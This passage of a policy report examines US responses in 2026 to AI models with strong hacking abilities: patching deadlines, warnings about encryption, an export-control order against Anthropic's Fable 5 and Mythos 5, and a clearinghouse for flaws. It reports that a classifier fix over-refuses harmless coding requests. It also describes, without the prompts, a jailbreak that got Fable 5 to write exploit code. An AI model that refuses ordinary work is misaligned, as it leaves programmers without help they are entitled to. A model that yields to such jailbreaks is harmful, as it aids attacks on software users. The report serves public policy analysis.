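The government could publish the criteria while keeping sensitive names secret. Publishing the partners' names might show hackers where to look for a powerful model to steal or misuse, but Anthropic named its main Glasswing partners in April.

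Critics of the secrecy also argue that it favours large developers. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House previewed the framework to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source ones. The invited companies can plan a launch around the review, but a start-up may not know that its model is likely to be covered until late in development, when it could lose customers or investors by waiting a month.

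Some in the industry told Nolan that buyers could come to prefer closed models that seem "government-approved", even if the government never intended its review as an endorsement. But being outside the framework could also help open-weight developers, since they would face fewer obstacles while trying to catch up. There are no figures yet on lost sales or abandoned releases to show which effect is larger.

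The trusted-partner list could similarly favor some companies outside the AI industry. A bank that gets a model weeks before its competitor can repair its systems sooner and may find other profitable uses for the model. Protect Democracy points out that the competitor would not know it was behind, and that a business customer cannot tell whether its software supplier has early access.

The administration could publish the procedure and the criteria for partners without revealing the threshold. Large companies' advantage comes mainly from these unclassified parts of the framework, and publishing them would do little to help attackers because most of that danger lies in the benchmark. A small developer still could not predict its model's exact score, but it would know whom to ask and how long it might have to wait.

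## Guidance and binding directives on patching and encryption

Early access to a model helps defenders only if they repair their systems. A government can order or advise those repairs without the cooperation of the model's developer. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for such directives. Eight days later, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix flaws in their software.

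CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) cites AI as one of its reasons, because AI may help attackers turn a newly published fix into an attack in less time. Its legal basis is a federal information security statute that lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue binding directives to civilian agencies. The directive does not cover national security systems or certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. It does not bind private companies, but CISA encourages them to follow it.

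### Four questions that set the deadline

An agency has to answer four questions about each flaw. Is the vulnerable machine reachable from the internet? Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used? Can an attacker reliably automate every step, from finding a target to breaking in? Does the attack give total or only partial control of the software?

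The answers can combine in 16 ways. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each combination, and the table below rearranges that list.

| Exposed to the internet? | Automatable? | Control gained | Deadline if not in the catalogue | Deadline if in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
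| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

"Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be a long way off. Even a flaw that gives total control can stay unpatched until then if the machine is not exposed, attackers cannot automate the attack and nobody is known to have exploited the flaw.

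The check for intruders, which CISA calls forensic triage, is necessary because a patch does not remove someone who has already broken in. Under CISA's recommended schedule, as summarised by the law firm blog Inside Privacy, an agency decides within two hours of the catalogue entry whether the flaw needs a check. It then saves evidence that would be lost if the machine were switched off, patches the machine within a day, and finishes a report within three days.

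An agency can sometimes get more time to patch a flaw by changing the conditions that set the deadline, for example by taking a machine off the internet. If attackers can automate the attack and gain total control, disconnecting the machine extends the deadline from 3 days to 60. The deadline remains 3 days once the flaw is in the catalogue.

The directive replaced two older ones. One, from 2019, covered systems connected to the internet. The more important one, from November 2021, created the catalogue and gave agencies 14 days to fix most flaws in it, or six months for flaws identified before 2021, as Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains. Only the flaw's age affected the deadline, so agencies had as long to fix a flaw on a public website as on a forgotten internal server.

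### Two flaws from August 2026

On 26 August CISA added six flaws to the catalogue. ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance website, describes why two of them got very different deadlines.

One vulnerability was in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that connects an organisation's network to the internet. Anyone online could reach the equipment, attackers could automate the attack, and success gave them total control. Attackers had already begun exploiting the vulnerability and had left small programs on some devices that let them run commands there. Because the vulnerability had the worst answer to all four questions, agencies had until 29 August, three days later, to fix it.

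The other flaw, in a Linux component called libuser, was eleven years old. It doesn't help an outsider get in, but someone who already has access to the machine can use it to take full control. Attackers had used this flaw too. The attack can't be automated on an internal server, so the deadline there is 14 days, and CISA set it for 9 September. On a public web server, the deadline for the same flaw would be three days, because the first test is whether the machine is publicly exposed. Under the 2021 directive's default deadlines, agencies would have had 14 days to fix the NetScaler flaw and six months to fix the libuser one.

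The NetScaler flaw also shows how much the deadlines depend on early information. Citrix released a fix on 30 June and described the flaw as a cause of instability, which sounds like partial control. On 14 August the security firm watchTowr published a working attack that gave full control, and break-ins began soon afterwards. If an agency had believed Citrix's description and thought attackers could not automate the attack, the table would have given it 60 days from the release of the fix. That deadline was also 29 August, so an agency could have met it and still been hacked two weeks earlier.

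### Whether agencies can meet the deadlines

No compliance figures exist yet for the new timetable, because agencies do not have to follow it in full until 7 December 2026. CISA was already setting three-day deadlines in August, 140 days after the Mythos announcement, but those deadlines are not evidence that agencies installed the patches. According to SecurityWeek, the earlier rules required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise them for missing deadlines.

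The best figures on earlier patching come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Two CISA officials cited the report in a blog post, which CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes. In 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full repair rose to 43 days. These figures cover organisations in general, most of which the catalogue does not bind, so they cannot show whether federal agencies did better because they had to comply.

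CISA expects agencies to find the time by postponing less urgent work. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that he expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them, CyberScoop reported. The two views are compatible, because urgent flaws may be a small share of the total and still arrive every week. The 1% is a share of all flaws, most of which nobody has exploited, whereas three of the seven flaws that CISA added to the catalogue on 25 and 26 August had three-day deadlines.

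The law firm Wiley calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It also points out that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not yet listed. These omissions matter more as AI improves, because a model that finds a new flaw lets its user attack before a patch or a catalogue entry exists.

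Agencies also need reliable answers to the four questions. CISA says it publishes three of the answers for every flaw with a standard public identifier, so agencies need only determine whether their machines are exposed. But Garrity found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA had rated only 45.8% of flaws on the criteria the directive uses. Garrity's company sells the missing ratings, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Even specialists can misread the rules. Tenable, which sells software for finding flaws, wrote that every catalogued flaw that gives an attacker total control has a three-day deadline, but CERT/CC's table gives 14 days if the machine is not exposed and the attack is not automatable.

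Another weakness is that the directive rates each flaw separately, while attackers often combine them, as CAISI's testers did with ChatGPT Agent. Securin, also a security vendor, gives the example of a minor internal flaw that lets an attacker move through a network after getting in through a different flaw.

The directive also affects some private companies through FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use. FedRAMP had planned to make similar rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after the directive, it moved those dates to 7 December 2026 and 7 March 2027. Cloud providers that don't comply by the March date will lose their certification, so they face a clearer penalty than the agencies do. FedRAMP is also more cautious than the directive when a rating is missing. It tells providers to assume that attackers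 can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Most government advice on AI misuse has no deadlines or penalties. The main American guidance is NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The US AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, and the document was still a draft when the institute became CAISI that June.

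The drafts advise developers to predict how someone might misuse a model, measure the danger before release, protect the weights from theft, and watch for misuse afterwards. The second draft added more on cyber, chemical and biological risks and on open-weight models. Several leading developers do much of this, but that is poor evidence that they followed NIST, because Anthropic and OpenAI both published policies for testing dangerous abilities in 2023, before the first draft. NIST may have learned as much from them as they did from NIST.

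The international guidance on AI agents and the July 2026 guidance on disclosing vulnerabilities are also advisory. Because such guidance is optional, nobody has to report whether they followed it. To find out, a researcher would need to compare companies' practices before and after publication.

CISA's catalogue has a better record of influencing people it doesn't bind. ComplianceHub reports that business contracts and insurers' questionnaires now cover how quickly a company repairs listed flaws. The catalogue is easier to use than a general guide because it names specific flaws and gives a date for each. But Verizon's 26% figure shows that even specific, free and widely used advice can fall far short when most readers don't have to follow it.

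### The encryption warnings of December 2026

In December 2026, governments asked for a much larger repair. Websites, banks and phones depend on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers with no prior contact set up a secret connection and lets a device check that an update is genuine. Its security comes from mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one common method, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a problem about points on a curve.

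A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST has published post-quantum standards based on different mathematics. Organisations had expected to take several years to switch. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 brought the deadline for federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030.

At some point in the months before December, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models separately discovered weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography in use. Quantum computers were not the main concern with these weaknesses. Both companies told the US government and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. According to The Rupture Brief (2026), the companies have not published exact dates for the discoveries, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the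 government took to respond.

On 2 December, NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. CISA's patching directive does not cover these systems. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but it did not name the companies or the algorithms. It told organisations to list where they use vulnerable cryptography, require the new standards in purchases, and prioritise equipment whose built-in cryptography may be impossible to update later.

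The advice was not binding, but it reinforced a binding requirement that new purchases for national security systems use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

The same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". In its own notice, the NSA called them part of a "significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions, according to The Rupture Brief. Both can be true, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a working attack. A diplomatic cable that must stay secret for twenty years is therefore already at risk, while an ordinary card payment probably isn't.

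Late that night eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, urged organisations to switch "as soon as possible". The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Richard Horne, told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but recommended a "measured approach" overall. By 3 December British officials had confirmed a previously undisclosed discovery affecting cryptography in use and said it posed no immediate threat. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects this and other reactions.

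On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI revealed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their discoveries. They said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies did not say which algorithms were weak and will not publish their methods. Both companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

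That change of plan resulted from the discoveries rather than the NSA's advice, since the companies knew about the weaknesses before the NSA did. Hours after the warning, the owners of four bitcoin wallets untouched since the currency's first year moved 50 bitcoin from each to a newer, more secure type of address. The timing suggests that the warning prompted this quicker reaction, though nobody has confirmed it. It is too early to tell whether the warning has had an effect on hospitals, banks and agencies.

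### Urging action without giving the reason

Keeping a software flaw secret until a fix is ready works because most users can get the fix soon afterwards. But replacing the cryptography in a country's banks, satellites and medical devices takes years, so waiting for everyone to finish would mean saying nothing until the 2030s. Publishing the method now would put everyone who had not switched at risk. The government and the companies therefore announced that a weakness exists and what to do about it, but not where it is.

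Anthropic could be more open about an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, that its researchers had developed with Mythos Preview earlier in 2026. It told HAWK's designers in June, gave the US government and industry partners advance copies, and then published the attack in full. Publishing the attack carried little risk because few if any people depended on HAWK, and it let other cryptographers check the work.

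The strongest argument for secrecy in the December case is that the advice is the same whichever algorithm is weak. Organisations already had to move to the post-quantum standards because of quantum computers. If the discoveries turn out to be less serious than they sound, those organisations will have done necessary work early, at some extra cost.

But the missing details affect what an organisation should do first. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the wording of the NSA's advice that common elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought, while RSA might be acceptable for now. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that anything using either method is affected. An organisation that cannot switch to the new standards for two years might fall back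 on RSA if it believed Valsorda, but it would gain nothing if Prince's assumption is correct.

Secrecy also caused a more dangerous misunderstanding. Earlier that week, Anthropic had published papers on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards. Otto's report on 2 December linked the NSA's advice to those papers. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the new standards were the weak ones and put off adopting them, the opposite of what the NSA wanted. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said the discoveries were unrelated. The government could have said so in one sentence on the first day without helping an attacker.

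A warning without reasons also depends on trust in whoever issues it, and the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. The British confirmation and the companies' statement help, but neither gives outsiders anything to test. If the attack is practical, the companies could demonstrate it by breaking a new key created by independent cryptographers, without explaining how. However, this would reveal which algorithm was weak. Confidential review by a panel of outside experts would reveal less, but the public would have to trust the panel.

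The secret may not last, whatever the government does. Rivals now know that the older cryptography has weaknesses and that AI models can find them, which could help them search. The joint statement acknowledges that "American labs are not the only research labs". AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. If the lag in mathematics is at all similar, others could find the weaknesses long before federal agencies' 2030 deadline.

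This makes unequal access to information a practical problem as well as an unfair one. Cloudflare can use what it learned in a briefing to plan its repairs, while a small hospital has only the public advice and probably depends on its suppliers to carry it out. The government could narrow the gap by saying which kinds of system to replace first and when it expects to publish the details. The NSA's advice partly addresses the order of replacement by prioritizing hardware that is difficult to update, but neither its announcement nor the companies' joint statement gives a date for full disclosure.

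## The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Patching directives and encryption warnings push defenders to catch up with AI models but don't restrict the models themselves. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to cut off access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on Tuesday 9 June. Both shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking requests and was open to anyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. By the night of Friday 12 June, no customer could use either.

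| Date (2026) | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 0 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | 2 | Amazon's chief executive tells officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | 3 | The Commerce Department sends its order; Anthropic disables both models |
| 14–16 June | 5–7 | Anthropic's engineers meet officials in Washington, and the talks stall |
| 18 June | 9 | Four members of Congress send the department twelve questions |
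| 23 June | 14 | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | 17 | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | 21 | The department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | 22 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### From a jailbreak report to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found the jailbreak while stress-testing Fable 5. Their way of prompting the model got past some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, happened to mention the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, but added that he was worried about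 the hacking abilities of every frontier model, not only Anthropic's.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials were uneasy before any of these calls. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to get Mythos, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have settled an argument that was already under way.

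The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. By all three accounts, Anthropic had less than a day to respond and left the models running. Malaysia's communications commission, by comparison, sent X two notices over eight days before it blocked Grok.

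The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. Anthropic had disabled both models by about 10 p.m., less than five hours later and about a day after Jassy's call.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped Americans

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets his department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system. To control a new item, BIS can publish a rule and invite comments, which is slow, or it can privately notify one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement in a letter applies immediately.

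BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. A public rule often follows. The Anthropic letter was far broader because it covered every foreign national.

The order could reach people inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. If a chip company in Texas shows a restricted design to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it has made an export to India, even though the design never left the building. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

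Lutnick applied the same idea to the use of a chatbot. He required a licence before Anthropic made either model available "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would cover a Canadian using Fable 5 in Seattle and, if read literally, an American using it in Toronto. He threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter.

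Americans in the United States could still lawfully use Fable 5 under the order, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An IP address suggests a customer's location but not their nationality. Because the order took effect at once, Anthropic could not build a verification system first, so the company cut off everyone. Its foreign staff lost access too, which risked excluding some of the people who could repair the safeguards.

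Two weeks later, the department avoided the nationality problem with a second letter that approved named organisations together with their foreign employees, so nobody had to check individual passports. A first letter written this way might have let many American hospitals and software companies keep their access to the models, but drawing up the list would have taken longer than an afternoon.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

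Some lawyers took the order seriously. The export attorney Loveless (2026) points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, published three days after the order, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the order's legal framework "facially plausible", unlike the earlier attempt to brand Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The framework's plausibility depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting.

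The model's weights are the best candidate for the controlled item, since they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would have restricted some of Anthropic's foreign employees but hardly any of its users.

The government could instead argue that the model's answers are exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify as technology. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. But Lutnick did not make this argument in his letter. He named the two models, not any category of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers might help someone build.

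That leaves access itself, which the letter restricted. But BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. All three were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

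The best reply is probably that repeated access can leak some of what makes a model valuable through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a close comparison in ordinary software, where a skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program, known as object code, to something like its source code. The deemed-export rule nevertheless excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make a program's release a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

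The letter's purpose also raised doubts. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, section 744.22 of the export regulations, deals with the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department factual grounds to worry about those services, but the firm found no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

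The other provision, section 4817 of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June two Republicans and two Democrats in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process they said this section requires. They also asked what evidence the department had and how Anthropic could get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters do not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about letters under section 744.22, but that does not answer the members' question about section 4817.

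Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The regulations also exempt some widely distributed software. Other statutes would not obviously have served the government better. According to Harvard Law Review, the president's emergency economic powers would have been an even weaker basis, since they expressly cannot be used to restrict "informational materials".

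The order ended before any court ruled on its legality. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its litigation software on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the department's powers under the export-control act and other laws, and asked the court to vacate it. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

### What officials feared and what Anthropic wanted

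The letter gave no reason for the restriction, so the government's case comes mainly from officials' later statements. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blamed Anthropic's reaction to the warning. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

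Semafor reported another motive for the order, a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic replied that the White House "didn't raise Chinese access to Mythos" when the two discussed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

The form of the order fits the fear about China better than the fear about the jailbreak, since an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have complied fully while leaving the unrepaired model available to American criminals. The order dealt with the jailbreak only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written.

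Some observers suspected the order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by publicly celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Sacks denied any connection. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such assessments. The government has not published that evaluation. Publishing it would be the most direct way to answer the suspicion.

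Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a release. Days before the order, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said this power should belong to a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. The company had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but many AI security experts supported its technical premise, telling reporters that every current model is open to some kind of jailbreak.

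### The terms of the return

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June, lifting the licence requirement for providing Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. This interim result was strange, because the order began with a flaw in Fable's safeguards, yet Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. It makes sense only if the department trusted the listed users more than it trusted any filter. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

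Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a letter seen by Reuters, which said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

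Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments, promising the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, engineers to work alongside government testers, computing power for joint research, and quick warning of serious jailbreaks. Much of this resembles what Executive Order 14409 had invited developers to offer ten days before the export-control order. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years and might have agreed to much of this anyway, but it made these promises while its newest products were offline.

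### The request to OpenAI

The government was less strict with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Before it launched, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had made such a request in advance. OpenAI released the model on 26 June to around 20 companies.

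According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". This supports the accounts in which officials chose the first users rather than just receiving a list of them. CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July.

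A White House official disputed that the administration had cleared anything, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rest with the companies (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). This is formally correct, since OpenAI had no order to obey, whereas Anthropic faced possible prosecution. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline, and it complied despite saying publicly that the arrangement kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others.

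The request did much less damage to users, because they lost nothing they already relied on. It also gave OpenAI time to talk to testers before a crisis. But a customer such as Legion would have struggled to challenge it, because there was no legal order for a court to vacate. The export letter was harsher, but Congress could question it and a court could have reviewed it.

### Whether the weakness was fixed, and whether it was unusual

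Anthropic fixed the reported weakness by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials had wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. The officials did not get such guardrails, which no developer knows how to build.

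Other models shared the alleged weakness. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of them. In its own defence, Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models that it tested on writing the exploit code succeeded, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask.

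The administration answered that no other model was a comparable threat because none reached the level of Mythos. That would justify treating Fable 5 differently if the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos-level abilities, but no public evidence shows that it did. Officials may have classified evidence that it could, but the published tests suggest that Amazon's method got Fable 5 to answer only borderline requests among those it was supposed to refuse.

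When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, a user who repeats Amazon's request may get much the same help from it. Anthropic has not reported anyone using the jailbreak to cause harm, so the shutdown is not known to have stopped any attack.

The order may still have improved safety somewhat. It made Anthropic fix a bypass in about two weeks that the company had first dismissed as minor, and it gave officials better access to future models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) is sceptical of the larger strategy, because tight restrictions on valuable technology do not fully stop it from spreading, and holding back a finished model does not slow development of the next one.

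### What the shutdown cost

Fable 5 was offline for 18 days. Anthropic described it as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, though it had been out for only three days. The company's other models kept working, so most customers could fall back on an older one. Customers that had rebuilt their products around Fable 5, as Legion said it had, were worse off.

Defenders on the approved list lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and other defenders lost it for longer. Nobody has counted the flaws they would have repaired in that time. On 14 June, more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

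The order has ended, but the new classifier introduced to fix the jailbreak still flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. As a result, programmers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak have more requests refused.

### How allies reacted

Britain asked for an exemption that weekend. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that a source said there was "zero chance" of one. The order shut Britain out even though its testers at AISI had helped check Fable 5's safeguards before launch. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had indicated any relaxation would more likely be global. The eventual relaxation for Fable 5 was global.

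The order prompted European politicians who agree on little else to amplify calls for AI sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign AI. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), they included the French far-right leader Jordan Bardella, the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders and Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party. The European Commission called the episode another reason for technological autonomy.

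Countries calling for sovereignty would find it hard to build their own frontier models. RUSI warns that they may rely more on open-weight models instead, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A shift to open-weight models would be a poor result for a policy against misuse, because these are the models governments can control least.

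Access for allies did not return to normal when the order ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which of Glasswing's foreign partners could have Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving it to AISI for testing, while similar American organisations did get it. The order may have made Anthropic more cautious about disputes with Washington over foreign access, though the company may have had other reasons for not giving AISI the model.

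### Later use of the power

No second is-informed letter to an AI developer is on the public record. This is weak evidence that none was sent, since BIS sends such letters privately and this one became public because Anthropic announced it. In July, Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS can restrict the spread of their models if they ignore the route in Executive Order 14409, S&P Global reported. His remark is the clearest official statement linking the order's voluntary review to a compulsory power.

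In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did regulate remote computing, but through controls on chip exports. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, with 60 days for public comment afterwards.

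The new rule avoids the hardest legal question about the June letter, because a chip shipped to a foreign data centre is an export in the ordinary sense. It also applies to every company in the same position and identifies the countries of concern. BIS could do something similar for models. Mayer Brown suggests publishing a temporary control that sets out which technical features worry the government, so that a developer could tell before launch whether its model needed a licence.

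## Public-private bodies, pledges and the federal task force

The June export-control order worked by threatening one company with prosecution. Over the following months, the Trump administration also set up bodies and agreements that companies join voluntarily. Some do operational work, such as checking reports of software flaws and getting the flaws fixed, while others give advice or record promises. An operational body takes effect when it handles its first case. The effect of a pledge is much harder to observe, because it depends on a company doing something it would not have done anyway.

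### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Gold Eagle is a federal clearinghouse for software flaws that people find with AI. Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form it, according to the law firm K&L Gates' alert *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House (2026) announced the launch on 14 July, 42 days after the order and 98 days after the Mythos announcement. The clearinghouse was already receiving reports by then, so it may have met the deadline or started up to 12 days late.

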